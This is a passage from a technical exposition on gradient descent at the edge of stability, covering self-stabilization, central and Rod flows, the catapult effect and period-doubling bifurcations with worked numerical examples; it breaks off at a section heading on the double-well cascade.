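For a numerical example, take η = 0.01, α = 50 and β = 20,000. The threshold is 200, and the balance point is x² = 0.005, or about 0.071 for the size of x. Iterating the two equations from x = 0.01 and a sharpness of exactly 200 gives the following:

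| Step | Size of x | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 200.0 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 204.9 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 209.6 |
| 30 | 0.072 | 212.8 |
| 41 | 0.189 | 198.1 |
| 50 | 0.064 | 183.4 |
| 60 | 0.012 | 187.1 |
| 70 | 0.004 | 192.0 |
| 86 | 0.002 | 200.0 |

For the first 30 steps the oscillation is too small to matter, and the sharpness rises by up to 0.5 per step. The oscillation grows faster and faster, and at step 30 it passes the balance value of 0.071 and the sharpness starts to fall. The oscillation keeps growing for another 11 steps because the sharpness is still above the threshold of 200. By then the sharpness is falling by about 3 per step, so it drops far below the threshold. The oscillation then fades, and progressive sharpening slowly brings the sharpness back to 200.

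The loss spikes in the middle of this cycle. It exceeds its value on the valley floor by about x²/η, which is 0.5 at the balance point and 3.6 at step 41.

### Fast flips and slow cycles

The table shows only the size of x because its sign flips at every step. The size and the sharpness change much more slowly, so a pair of differential equations can approximate them. With a for the size of x and t for the number of steps,

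da/dt = ηya and dy/dt = η(α − ½βa²)

Damian and colleagues point out that a change of variables turns this into the Lotka–Volterra predator–prey model, a standard example of negative feedback. Near the balance point, the solutions are small cycles with a period of 2π/(η√(2α)) steps, or about 63 steps in the example. This period doesn't depend on β, which affects only the size of the oscillation. Larger cycles take longer, such as the 86-step cycle in the table.

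The first overshoot is higher when the oscillation is smaller as the sharpness crosses the threshold, because a smaller oscillation takes longer to grow and the sharpness rises further in the meantime. Along any solution of the slow equations, the quantity z − ln z + y²/α stays constant, where z = βa²/(2α). A start at 0.01 gives a maximum excess sharpness of about 12, and a start at 0.001 gives about 19.

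The slow equations produce closed loops, but in the step-by-step equations a small deviation from the balance point grows by a factor of √(1 + 2αη²) per step, which comes to 37% per cycle in the example. The table also shows this growth, where the cycle starts at x = 0.010 and ends at 0.002, so the next one will be larger. In the neural networks that Damian and colleagues trained, however, x settled at the balance point after a few cycles.

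The damping must come from terms that the pair leaves out. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) identifies one candidate using a two-variable example in which the valley has the shape ½(s + ζx)x². Here s is the curvature at the floor, and ζ measures how much steeper one wall is than the other. The cycles grow when ζ² is below 2/9 and shrink when it is above. Real networks seem to behave like the more lopsided case as long as only one eigenvalue is at the edge. Berthier leaves open which feature of their loss causes this.

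### Descent under a cap on the sharpness

Over a full cycle the sharpness returns to its starting value, so its average change per step, α − ½βx², must be zero. The average of x² is therefore 2α/β, however large the cycle is. In the table the size of x varies almost a hundredfold, yet the average of x² over the 86 steps is 0.0050, the same as at the balance point.

This makes it easy to calculate where the weights go in the long run. The average push from the oscillation is −½η(2α/β)∇λ. Adding it to the ordinary gradient step gives

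average step = −η [∇L − (∇L · ∇λ / ‖∇λ‖²) ∇λ]

The bracketed term is the gradient with its component along ∇λ removed. So on average, gradient descent at the edge moves in the direction that lowers the loss most without changing the sharpness. Damian and colleagues call this the constrained trajectory, because it is the path gradient descent on L takes under the constraint λ ≤ 2/η. Lowering the learning rate raises the limit 2/η, which is why the sharpness then starts rising again.

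The loss falls along this path because the direction left after removing one component of the gradient still points downhill. The oscillation adds a bounded amount to the loss, which outweighs this decrease over a few steps but not over thousands. Training can also be fast at the edge because, in the analysis with one unstable eigenvalue, only the directions u and ∇λ are blocked, and the weights can take large steps in all others.

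Damian and colleagues prove that the actual weights stay close to the constrained trajectory and that the two equations, with coefficients that change over time, describe the difference. The proof requires continued progressive sharpening, a single eigenvalue at the edge, and limits on the third and fourth derivatives. It covers only a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√α), the time scale of one cycle, so it doesn't guarantee convergence.

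The experiments covered longer stretches of training. Damian and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a small Transformer to classify the sentiment of sentences, all with squared error. Gradient descent moved away from gradient flow at a steady rate but stayed close to the constrained trajectory throughout. The predicted loss and sharpness matched the measured values within individual cycles. In some other runs, especially with logistic loss, the fourth derivatives exceeded the limit, and the researchers needed a more general version of the equations.

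### The central flow

Several eigenvalues often reach 2/η together, and the oscillations along their eigenvectors then interact. With k such directions, the dynamics involve on the order of k² interacting quantities and are often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided this problem by modeling only the local time average of the weights. They call their differential equation for that average the central flow. With one eigenvalue at the edge it is

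dθ/dt = −η [∇L(θ) + ½σ²∇λ(θ)], where σ² = 2α/β

Here θ is the averaged position and σ² is the variance of the oscillation. Cohen and colleagues get the same balance point for σ² without following any cycle. They observe that the sharpness stays near 2/η and solve for the only σ² that keeps it there. While the sharpness is below the threshold, σ² is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. It also returns to gradient flow if α becomes negative, because the loss gradient alone then moves the weights away from the edge.

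For several directions, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ²:

dθ/dt = −η [∇L(θ) + ½∇⟨H(θ), Σ⟩]

H is the Hessian, and ⟨H, Σ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, so it measures the curvature along the directions in which the weights oscillate. Σ must be a valid covariance matrix, have variance only along eigenvectors of H with eigenvalue 2/η, and stop those eigenvalues from rising further. These conditions, together with a rule for when an eigenvalue may drop below 2/η, determine Σ uniquely. Finding Σ requires solving a small optimization problem at every moment.

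The central flow separates two effects of the learning rate. A higher rate moves the weights faster along their path, and it also lowers the cap of 2/η, which changes the path. Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along the central flow. It falls no faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point. The measured training loss exceeds the loss on the central flow by the trace of Σ divided by η, because the actual weights are up on the valley walls. The loss on the central flow is similar to what one gets by averaging the weights over recent steps or by reducing the learning rate at the end of training.

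#### Tests on real networks

Cohen and colleagues ran gradient descent and the central flow side by side from the same starting weights. They used six architectures: a convolutional network, a ResNet, a Vision Transformer, an LSTM, a Transformer and a Mamba model. The first three classified images from a subset of CIFAR-10, and the others learned to sort sequences. They trained each architecture with squared error and with cross-entropy.

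In one run of the Vision Transformer at η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached the same value at about step 3,600. Gradient flow then drifted away from the actual weights, while the central flow stayed near them. Later in the run, when three eigenvalues were at the edge, the central flow correctly predicted the variance of the oscillation along each of their directions, even though the individual swings looked erratic. Across the experiments, it also generally matched the averaged loss curve and the network's outputs on individual examples.

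These results are strong evidence that the oscillation affects the long-term path only through its variance. They provide less evidence about why the sharpness stays at 2/η, because the central flow assumes that it does.

The approximation gets worse in several situations:

- At higher learning rates, the gap between the central flow and the real weights grows faster. At very high rates, gradient descent sometimes diverges in the middle of training, which the central flow never does.
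- Kinks in the network hurt accuracy. When Cohen and colleagues gradually replaced a smooth activation function with ReLU, the match deteriorated.
- Very large spikes can throw the real weights off the predicted path, and sometimes the third-order expansion is not accurate enough. Both problems are more common with cross-entropy than with squared error, for reasons that remain unclear.

The derivation is informal, and the original version covers neither mini-batches nor momentum. Computing the flow also takes so much compute that the tests had to use small networks and datasets.

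### Models that keep the oscillation

Four papers from 2026 add back some of what the central flow averages away, or explain when averaging is justified.

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, treat two consecutive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod. The vector from the middle of the rod to one end reverses at every step, so no smooth equation can follow it. But the outer product of this vector with itself is a matrix that stays the same when the vector reverses. Rod Flow is a pair of differential equations for the midpoint and this matrix. It evaluates the gradient at both ends of the rod, where the weights are, and the equations imply a stability limit of 2/η on a quadratic without assuming it. In tests on three small networks, which began only after training had settled at the edge, Rod Flow was more accurate than the central flow for the convolutional network and somewhat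 less accurate for the fully connected network and the Transformer.

The first arrival at the edge is harder to model, and *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) focuses on it. Edge Flow has separate equations for the center, direction and size of the oscillation. The size grows when the sharpness is above 2/η and shrinks when it is below, as in the slow equations of self-stabilization. This feedback caps the sharpness, so the cap doesn't have to be assumed. Because the oscillation takes time to grow, Edge Flow reproduces the overshoot in sharpness and the fading fluctuations that follow, whereas the central flow holds the sharpness at 2/η from the start. Each step of Edge Flow requires only two gradients and one Hessian-vector product.

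Edge Flow suggests ways to reduce the first loss spike. In a small fully connected network, Marion suppressed the spike by moving the center in finer steps, and self-stabilization continued as before. Starting from a larger oscillation reduced the spike and the overshoot in sharpness, as the slow equations predict. Marion infers that a little noise along the sharpest direction might make large training runs more stable, but has not tested this at scale.

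#### Three time scales

Berthier asked when the central flow would be exactly right. Berthier splits the loss into g + εh, where g forms a steep valley with a surface of minima and the small term εh moves the weights along that surface. The analysis shrinks ε rather than the learning rate η, which is the standard choice, because 2/η becomes infinite as η vanishes and training then never reaches the edge. As ε shrinks, three time scales separate. The oscillation flips sign every step, a self-stabilization cycle takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. The central flow describes the movement along the valley, and the cycles appear as a correction of relative size √ε.

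This derivation is a formal expansion without a proof of convergence, and Berthier describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. It also assumes that the weights stay near the stable part of the valley. In the two-variable example, that assumption fails if nothing pushes the weights sideways. The oscillation then decays to almost nothing before the sharpness reaches 2/η, the weights travel far past the threshold, and the eventual correction is so large that training diverges.

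Berthier's equations also explain why the fluctuations persist when a second eigenvalue reaches the edge. Holding two eigenvalues down generally requires an oscillation whose covariance matrix has rank two. Oscillation along one fixed line gives a matrix of rank one, so the line along which the weights oscillate has to keep changing. This pattern appeared in a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, where the fluctuations shrank while one eigenvalue was at the edge and settled at a higher level after the second arrived.

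#### One function behind both flows

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive both flows from a function of two positions that Litman introduced:

A(θ, θ′) = L(θ) + L(θ′) − ‖θ − θ′‖²/(2η)

Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), a gradient descent step from θ to θ′. Setting the derivative with respect to θ′ to zero gives the step from θ′ back to θ. Both derivatives are zero only if θ is a fixed point or if θ and θ′ form an orbit of period two. Rod Flow follows from moving the midpoint of θ and θ′ downhill on this function and their half-difference uphill. The central flow follows from approximating the loss as quadratic around the midpoint and solving for the oscillation at each moment. In terms of Berthier's time scales, Rod Flow averages over only the sign flips, while the central flow also averages over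 the self-stabilization cycles.

The derivation also fixed a problem with Rod Flow. Marion had noticed that the original version failed when training first reached the edge. Its matrix combined the oscillation with the steady drift of the weights, and the two are about equally large just after the onset. The new version tracks only the oscillation and follows gradient descent through the transition. The same paper derives versions of both flows for momentum and Adam.

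To get the timing right, Regis and Chewi had to add a minimum size for the oscillation. In exact arithmetic, the oscillation would shrink toward zero while the sharpness is below 2/η. In their experiments, however, rounding the weights to 32 bits keeps disturbing them by about 10⁻⁸, and the instability grows from these disturbances. The height of the first overshoot in sharpness therefore depends partly on numerical precision.

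### The catapult effect

The sharpness can also be above 2/η when training starts. Lewkowycz and colleagues found in 2020 that gradient descent may then "catapult" into a flatter region and converge there.

In a network with two weights, u and v, and a target of zero, oscillation can lower the curvature until training is stable again. The loss is L = ½u²v², which is zero along the line v = 0, and the curvature across that line is u². Each step of gradient descent multiplies v by 1 − ηu² and u by 1 − ηv², where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.5, the curvature threshold is 4. Starting from u = 2.2 and v = 0.1, the curvature is 4.84, so v alternates in sign and grows in magnitude. The loss rises from 0.024 to 0.25 in five steps. But u shrinks faster as v grows, and after those five steps the curvature has dropped to 3.7, below the threshold. The oscillation then dies out, and the weights settle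 at a minimum with curvature 2.8.

The force that lowers the curvature is the same as in self-stabilization. Along the line of minima, however, the gradient is zero, so α is also zero and nothing raises the sharpness again, which leaves a single excursion. At the edge of stability, by contrast, progressive sharpening keeps returning the weights to the threshold, and Cohen and colleagues compare the case of one unstable eigenvalue to a series of catapults.

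Self-stabilization can fail when the sharpness starts too far above the threshold. If the same example starts at u = 3, where the curvature is 9, v grows so fast that training diverges. Damian and colleagues suggest that this is why warmup, a gradual increase of the learning rate at the start of training, makes higher rates usable. Each small increase puts the sharpness only slightly above the new threshold, so self-stabilization can reduce it before the oscillation grows too large.

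### Steps of fixed length near a minimum

Arora, Li and Panigrahi gave a different account in 2022, in *Understanding Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*. One of the methods they analyzed is normalized gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length so that every step has length η. They assumed the weights are already close to a smooth surface of global minima.

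Steps of a fixed length can't shrink to zero, so the weights end up alternating between two points, η/2 to either side of the surface along the sharpest direction. The gradient there has length about λη/2, where λ is the sharpness. Dividing η by this length gives an effective learning rate of about 2/λ, which puts the weights at the edge of stability whatever the sharpness is.

The term ½x²∇λ is at work here as well. With x = η/2, and after division by the length of the gradient, it moves the weights along the surface by

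−(η²/4) ∇λ/λ

per step. The weights thus drift toward flatter minima, and it takes them on the order of 1/η² steps to cover a fixed distance.

Because the loss has no slope along the surface of minima, this account doesn't need progressive sharpening, and it describes a different situation from the original experiments, where the loss was still far from its minimum. Under normalized gradient descent, the sharpness keeps falling as long as flatter minima are within reach, rather than hovering at one level.

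## The threshold as a period-doubling bifurcation

Near a minimum of the loss, the instability at 2/η is a flip, or period-doubling, bifurcation. The minimum stops attracting the weights, and an orbit that alternates between two points either grows out of the minimum or shrinks into it. The third and fourth derivatives of the loss determine which happens, and so whether gradient descent keeps oscillating near the minimum or leaves it.

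### A flip, with or without momentum

When the sharpness λ rises past 2/η, the multiplier 1 − ηλ passes through −1, which is a flip, or period-doubling, bifurcation. The weights then jump from one side of the minimum to the other and return every second step. They would circle the minimum after a Hopf-type bifurcation, but that requires complex multipliers, and 1 − ηλ is real.

Momentum does allow complex multipliers. With Polyak momentum and coefficient β, the two multipliers μ that belong to a Hessian eigenvalue λ solve

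μ² − (1 + β − ηλ)μ + β = 0

The two multipliers are complex while ηλ lies between (1 − √β)² and (1 + √β)². As λ rises through this range, they move around a circle of radius √β, inside the unit circle, and meet on the negative real axis. Both are then real, and one moves inward while the other moves outward and reaches −1 at ηλ = 2 + 2β. For β = 0.9, they become real at ηλ ≈ 3.797, just below the stability limit of 3.8. The weights can therefore show damped oscillations over almost the whole stable range and still lose stability through a flip.

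With Nesterov momentum, the product of the two multipliers is β(1 − ηλ), which is negative once ηλ exceeds 1. A complex conjugate pair always has a positive product, so both multipliers are real well before ηλ reaches the stability limit, about 1.36 for β = 0.9.

The calculation for Polyak momentum dates from the 1960s. *A Nonlinear Time-Series Theory for Constant-step SGD with Momentum* (2026) applies it to noisy gradients on a quadratic loss. If the noise does not depend on the weights, two runs with the same noise approach each other at the rate set by these multipliers.

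### Soft and hard onset

A multiplier below −1 implies only that small deviations grow. What happens once they are no longer small depends on the shape of the loss farther out. Mulayoff and Stich (2026), in *On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD*, illustrate this with two losses of a single weight:

L(x) = x²/2 − x⁴/4 and L(x) = x²/2 + x⁴/4

Both functions have curvature 1 at the minimum x = 0, so the threshold for both is η = 2. The curvature falls with distance from the minimum in the first function and rises in the second.

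A weight jumps from x to −x when its step is exactly 2x long, that is, when ηL′(x) = 2x. For the first loss this gives x² = 1 − 2/η, which has a solution only when η is above 2. At η = 2.02 the weight alternates between about ±0.1, and at η = 2.1 between ±0.22. The orbit grows continuously from zero, and it attracts nearby weights for η between 2 and 3. Regis and Chewi give the general version for L = ½λx² − ¼Qx⁴ with Q > 0:

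x² = (λ − 2/η)/Q

The size of the oscillation thus grows as the square root of the excess curvature. This is a soft onset, or supercritical bifurcation. If the learning rate later drops below the threshold, the weight settles into the minimum. At much larger learning rates the motion becomes chaotic, and above η = 4 it diverges.

For the second loss, the same condition gives x² = 2/η − 1, so the orbit exists only below the threshold. It repels nearby weights and marks the edge of the region from which gradient descent converges. At η = 1.9 the edge is at about 0.23, so a weight that starts at 0.20 converges and one that starts at 0.25 diverges. The region shrinks to nothing as η approaches 2, and past the threshold every start except the minimum itself leads to divergence. This is called a subcritical bifurcation, or hard onset. A sharpness below 2/η therefore does not guarantee convergence,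 because a large enough disturbance can push the weight away from a minimum that is still stable.

### The first Lyapunov coefficient

A similar test works for any smooth loss of one weight. Let x be the distance from the minimum, and take all derivatives of L there. At the threshold, where η = 2/L″, one step of gradient descent is

x → −x − (η/2)L‴x² − (η/6)L⁗x³ + …

Applying this twice makes the x² terms cancel, which leaves

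x → x − 2c₁x³ + …, where c₁ = (η/6) · (3(L‴)²/L″ − L⁗)

The coefficient c₁ is the first Lyapunov coefficient. If c₁ is positive, two steps at the threshold bring the weight closer to the minimum. Slightly above the threshold, this inward movement balances the linear growth, and the weight settles into a small stable orbit. If c₁ is negative, two steps move the weight farther from the minimum, and the onset is hard. On a quadratic loss, c₁ is zero, so nothing limits the growth above the threshold.

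The two terms correspond to two ways in which an oscillation can reach lower curvature. A negative fourth derivative means that the curvature falls on both sides of the minimum. A nonzero third derivative means that one wall is steeper than the other, and the midpoint of the oscillation then shifts toward the gentler wall. For an oscillation that reaches a distance x to either side of its midpoint, the average curvature between the two ends is approximately

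L″ − (x²/6) · (3(L‴)²/L″ − L⁗)

The shift lowers the curvature whichever wall is steeper, so the third derivative appears squared. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* gives the one-weight expression without the square, as 3L‴/L″ − L⁗. This is a misprint, because the paper's general formula reduces to the squared version.

### The double well in full

The double well L(u) = (u² − 1)²/4 is simple enough to solve exactly, and it also describes a small network with two weights u and v and the loss ½(uv − 1)². If the weights start equal, they stay equal, and each follows gradient descent on the double well.

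At the minimum u = 1, the second, third and fourth derivatives are 2, 6 and 6. The threshold is therefore η = 1, and 3(L‴)²/L″ − L⁗ = 54 − 6 = 48. The onset is soft even though the fourth derivative is positive, because the third-derivative term outweighs it. The mirror-image minimum at u = −1 has L‴ = −6 and also gives 48. Without the square, the expression would give 3 at u = 1 and −15 at u = −1, which would predict opposite types of onset for two minima of the same shape.

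Now let the weight alternate between p and q:

q = p − η(p³ − p) and p = q − η(q³ − q)

Adding the two equations gives (p + q)(p² − pq + q² − 1) = 0. Subtracting them and dividing by q − p gives η(p² + pq + q² − 1) = 2. If both points lie in the same well, p + q is not zero, so the other factor must be. Combining the two conditions gives pq = 1/η, and then

p, q = ½ [√(1 + 3/η) ± √(1 − 1/η)]

The second square root is real only for η ≥ 1, so the orbit appears exactly at the threshold.

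The stability of the orbit that alternates between p and q depends on the product of the one-step multipliers at the two points, (1 − ηL″(p))(1 − ηL″(q)), which simplifies to 9 − 2(1 + η)². The orbit attracts nearby weights while this product is between −1 and 1, which holds for η between 1 and √5 − 1 ≈ 1.236.

| η | Upper point | Lower point | Factor on a deviation after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
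| 1.01 | 1.046 | 0.947 | 0.92 |
| 1.05 | 1.091 | 0.873 | 0.60 |
| 1.10 | 1.116 | 0.815 | 0.18 |
| 1.20 | 1.140 | 0.731 | −0.68 |
| 1.236 | 1.144 | 0.707 | −1.00 |

At η = 1.05, the orbit's midpoint is 0.982, slightly on the inner side of the minimum, where the loss rises less steeply. At η ≈ 1.236, the factor reaches −1 and the orbit's period doubles from two to four.

The case p + q = 0 gives a different orbit, which alternates between the two wells, at the points ±√(1 + 2/η). Nearby weights move away from this orbit, and any weight that starts farther from zero than these points diverges. At η = 1.05, the points are about ±1.70.

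These calculations show that the small orbit attracts weights already close to it. Chen and Bruna (2023) proved in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* that, for η between 1 and √4.5 − 1 ≈ 1.121, gradient descent reaches the orbit from any starting point between 0 and 1, except for a set of measure zero that leads to the minimum. The factor in the table passes through zero at the upper end of this range, so the orbit remains stable at learning rates well above those the proof covers.

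### The average curvature is exactly 2/η

A minimum with a stable orbit around it is sharper than 2/η, but the curvature that the orbit spans averages out to exactly 2/η. The proof takes two lines and works for any number of weights. If gradient descent alternates between p and q, then q − p = −η∇L(p) and p − q = −η∇L(q). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

2(q − p) = η[∇L(q) − ∇L(p)] = ηH̄(q − p)

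where H̄ is the average of the Hessian along the straight line from p to q. So q − p is an eigenvector of H̄ with eigenvalue 2/η. The argument requires neither a small oscillation nor a nearby minimum.

In the double well at η = 1.05, the curvature is 2.571 at the upper point and 1.286 at the lower one. The average over the whole segment is 1.905, which is 2/1.05. (The average of the two ends alone is 1.929.)

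With Polyak momentum, the velocity adds β(p − q) to the step from p, and the same subtraction gives an average curvature of (2 + 2β)/η. The possible period-two orbits are therefore the same as those of plain gradient descent with learning rate η/(1 + β).

Litman proves the statement in both directions in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*: the weights return after two steps if and only if the average Hessian along the step multiplies the step by 2/η. Real training rarely repeats itself exactly, so Litman also bounds the error:

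|average curvature along the step − 2/η| ≤ (distance moved in two steps) / (η × length of one step)

If, for example, the weights return after two steps to within a tenth of a step length of where they started, the average curvature along the first step is within 5% of 2/η. This explains why an oscillation that nearly reverses at every step occurs when the curvature is near the threshold, but not why training reaches such an oscillation.

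Litman's analysis also recovers the first Lyapunov coefficient, c₁, by expressing the loss, averaged over the two ends of the orbit, as a function of the oscillation's half-width alone. The fourth-order term of that function has the opposite sign to c₁ and determines whether the orbit appears above or below the threshold learning rate. In two-layer linear networks whose target has a single largest singular value, the orbit appears above the threshold and grows from zero. Extra hidden units don't change this, because they add only flat directions. In a small network of this kind, the measured oscillation grew as the square root of the learning rate's distance from the threshold, as predicted.

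### From one weight to many

Chen and Bruna introduced the condition 3(L‴)² > L″L⁗ to research on the edge of stability. They proved that, when L‴ is not zero, it guarantees period-two orbits at learning rates slightly above the threshold. For a squared error (g(x) − y)², where g is the model's output, it becomes

g′g‴ < 6(g″)²

at the solution. This holds for tanh, the sigmoid, the exponential and many other common functions, so a soft onset is the usual case when a curved function of one weight is fitted with squared error.

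Chen and Bruna then looked for the same orbit in larger problems. For the two-weight loss ½(xy − μ)² with η above 1/μ, even the flattest minimum, where x = y, is too sharp to be stable. They showed that unequal weights still become equal as they oscillate, as long as both stay positive and η is not too far above 1/μ. The weights then follow the double-well orbit. In matrix factorization, which approximates a target matrix by the product of two learned ones, they observed period-two orbits up to about 1.23 times the critical learning rate, close to the double well's limit of 1.236.

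In *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) considered a convex loss of one weight that is symmetric around its minimum and whose curvature falls steadily toward zero on both sides. Such a loss grows more slowly than a parabola, which they call subquadratic growth. Above the threshold, gradient descent on it converges to a single two-point orbit from almost every start, however large the learning rate is. They also trained VGG11 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and DenseNet121 on part of CIFAR-100 until the loss stopped falling, then measured the loss along the gradient direction. In all three networks, the loss grew subquadratically near the minimum.

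The assumption that the curvature falls on both sides of the minimum rules out a hard onset. It also excludes the double well, where the curvature rises on one side but the oscillation can still be stable. Subquadratic growth is therefore sufficient for a stable oscillation but not necessary.

#### Many runs on one curve

Song and Yun (2023), in *Trajectory Alignment*, connected the one-weight picture to networks by tracking only two numbers. One is the error p, the network's output minus its target. The other is

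q = 2 / (η‖∇f‖²)

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. At a minimum, ‖∇f‖² is the sharpness, so q is the threshold divided by the sharpness, and a value below 1 means that the minimum is unstable. If q stays fixed, the error approximately follows p → p − 2ℓ′(p)/q, where ℓ is the loss as a function of the error. For ℓ(p) = log cosh p, this map has a flip at q = 1. Below that, the error alternates between the two solutions of tanh(p)/p = q. At q = 0.9, for example, it alternates between about ±0.58.

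In a network, q changes slowly while the error oscillates. Song and Yun found that runs from different starting weights approached the same curve, q = tanh(p)/p, and then followed it to the point p = 0, q = 1, where the error is zero and the sharpness is 2/η. The pattern appeared in tanh networks with up to ten layers and was clearer in wider networks. Song and Yun proved the pattern for a two-layer linear network and for a single nonlinear neuron.

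All of this used a single training example, so the Hessian at a minimum has just one nonzero eigenvalue. The setting therefore excludes interactions between several sharp directions.

#### The exact condition

For many weights, Chen and Bruna had conjectured that a stable orbit requires the one-weight condition to hold along the sharpest direction. Mulayoff and Stich proved that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. Let v be the sharpest direction, λᵢ the Hessian eigenvalues, and Tᵢ the rate at which the curvature along v changes as the weights move along the i-th eigenvector. A stable orbit of period two appears next to the minimum if and only if

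3 Σᵢ Tᵢ²/λᵢ > L⁗ along v

The conjecture included only the term in which the i-th eigenvector is v. The other terms are never negative, so they only make stability easier to achieve.

Mulayoff and Stich give an example in which those terms make all the difference:

L(x, y) = x²/2 + y²/10 + kx²y + x⁴/10

The sharpest direction is x. Along it, the third derivative is zero and the fourth is positive, so x alone would have a hard onset. But an oscillation of size x pushes y to −5kx², which lowers the curvature along x by 10k²x², while the x⁴ term raises the average curvature by 0.4x². The reduction is larger than the increase when |k| > 0.2. In the experiment, gradient descent settled into a stable orbit for those values of k and diverged when |k| was smaller.

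This is the balance of self-stabilization, except that the pull of y back toward its minimum takes the place of progressive sharpening.

Each term in the sum is divided by λᵢ, so directions of low curvature contribute more. The oscillation can push the weights farther along these directions. The formula fails when λᵢ is zero, because nothing then pulls the weights back. Neural networks with more weights than they need have many directions where λᵢ is zero.

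### Convergence along a valley of minima

When nothing holds the weights back along a flat direction, they can drift to a flatter minimum and converge there. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, proved this for losses of the form l(xy), where x and y are weights and l is a loss of their product z. The minima form a curve, and the sharpness along it is l″ · (x² + y²). Gan calls l product-stable at a minimum if

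α = 3(l‴)² − l″l⁗ > 0

which is the one-weight condition applied to l.

Suppose the weights start close to a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above 2/η. The product z then behaves as if it followed gradient descent on l with the learning rate η(x² + y²), and it settles into a two-point oscillation. Meanwhile, every two steps multiply x² + y² by approximately

1 + 2η² l′(z) l′(z′)

where z and z′ are two consecutive values of the product. They lie on opposite sides of the minimum, so the slopes have opposite signs and the factor is below 1. The effective learning rate falls, the oscillation shrinks with it, and once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the weights converge. For small η, the final sharpness is close to

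2/η − 3(l″)⁴η/α

This result holds only if training does not start too close to the threshold. For two-class cross-entropy with a target probability of ½, the correction is 0.375η, so at η = 0.01 the sharpness ends about 0.004 below the threshold of 200.

Cross-entropy is product-stable everywhere, though its minimum exists at finite weights only if the target probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. The squared error l = (z − a)² has α = 0, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The two-weight loss ½(xy − a)² still has a soft onset, but the quantity 3ΣTᵢ²/λᵢ − L⁗, with zero eigenvalues left out, is only 96x²y²/(x² + y²)² at a minimum. This is close to zero when one weight is much larger than the other, so the oscillation has to grow large before anything limits it. That fits a result Gan attributes to Zhu and colleagues, that gradient descent on this loss ends at a sharpness well below 2/η.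 Adding layers changes this, since (zⁿ − a)² is product-stable for every n ≥ 2.

#### Gan's theorem for general losses

*A Bifurcation Theory Framework*, also by Gan, extends the result from two weights to any number. It considers a smooth surface of minima and makes four main assumptions:

- Every minimum on the surface has a single largest Hessian eigenvalue.
- The Hessian is zero only along the surface and curves upward in all other directions.
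- At some minimum θ* on the surface, the first Lyapunov coefficient is positive. Its formula is the one for many weights, with the directions along the surface left out.
- The sharpness changes at a nonzero rate along the surface at θ*.

If the loss also has continuous fourth derivatives, gradient descent with η = 2/λ(θ*) converges to a minimum on the surface from every starting point close enough to θ*.

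The learning rate puts θ* exactly at the threshold, and the fourth assumption ensures that both sharper and flatter minima lie nearby. If the weights start next to a sharper one, they oscillate across the valley while drifting along it. Every two steps move them by about −ηp² times the gradient of the sharpness along the surface, where p is the size of the oscillation. The positive coefficient keeps the oscillation small until the drift brings the weights to a minimum flat enough to be stable.

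### How real networks compare

#### Nearness to a minimum

Gan's theorem covers only starting points close to a minimum, and it does not specify how close. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, training reached the edge of stability while the loss was still far from its minimum. The theorem therefore describes the end of a run better than its middle. Gan lists progressive sharpening as an open problem. During most of training, the sharpness approaches and crosses the threshold gradually, which delays the visible oscillation.

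Cross-entropy loss with ordinary labels may have no minimum, because a network that classifies every training example correctly can usually keep lowering it by making its outputs larger.

#### A single largest eigenvalue

In many networks this assumption eventually fails when several eigenvalues reach 2/η together. A period-two orbit swings along a single line, which is generally not enough to keep two eigenvalues from rising. Litman's analysis allows several eigenvalues to reach the threshold at once and identifies the directions in which orbits can appear, but it does not determine which orbits are stable. Mulayoff and Stich leave the case of several nearly critical directions open. They expect it to involve combinations of fold and flip bifurcations, because flat directions have multipliers near +1 and the sharpest directions have multipliers near −1.

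Matrix factorization shows how a second unstable direction can end a stable oscillation. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two largest eigenvalues of the target matrix. Chen and Bruna found that gradient descent slightly above the critical learning rate stayed bounded only if η(s₁ + s₂) < 2, and diverged beyond that limit. At a balanced minimum, the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 2s₁ and the next is s₁ + s₂, so this condition keeps the second eigenvalue below 2/η. Neural networks at the edge of stability usually don't diverge when a second eigenvalue reaches 2/η, probably because they can still move to flatter regions, whereas in the factorization runs even the flattest minimum was too sharp to be stable.

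#### A positive coefficient

The few existing measurements support the theory. Chen and Bruna found that their condition held in multilayer networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Gan measured the many-weight version in a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. At both learning rates tested, 0.05 and 0.02, the coefficient was large and positive while the sharpness hovered around its threshold (40 and 100, respectively). Gan computed the coefficient during training rather than at a minimum, so the result shows that the loss had a stabilizing shape but does not confirm the theorem's conditions.

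According to Gan, no theory yet explains why the coefficient should be positive in trained networks. One plausible reason is the division by λᵢ in the exact condition. Networks have many directions of very low curvature, and if the sharpness varies even slightly along some of them, their terms can outweigh a positive fourth derivative. The coefficient is undefined at the kinks of ReLU networks, where the required derivatives don't exist.

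## Higher periods and chaos at larger learning rates

If the learning rate keeps rising, the two-point orbit around a minimum also loses stability. In the double well L(u) = (u² − 1)²/4, it is replaced by an orbit of period 4, then 8, 16 and so on, until the weight never repeats itself. Several small models of neural networks go through this entire period-doubling cascade, but networks trained on real data show only traces of it.

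### The cascade in the double well

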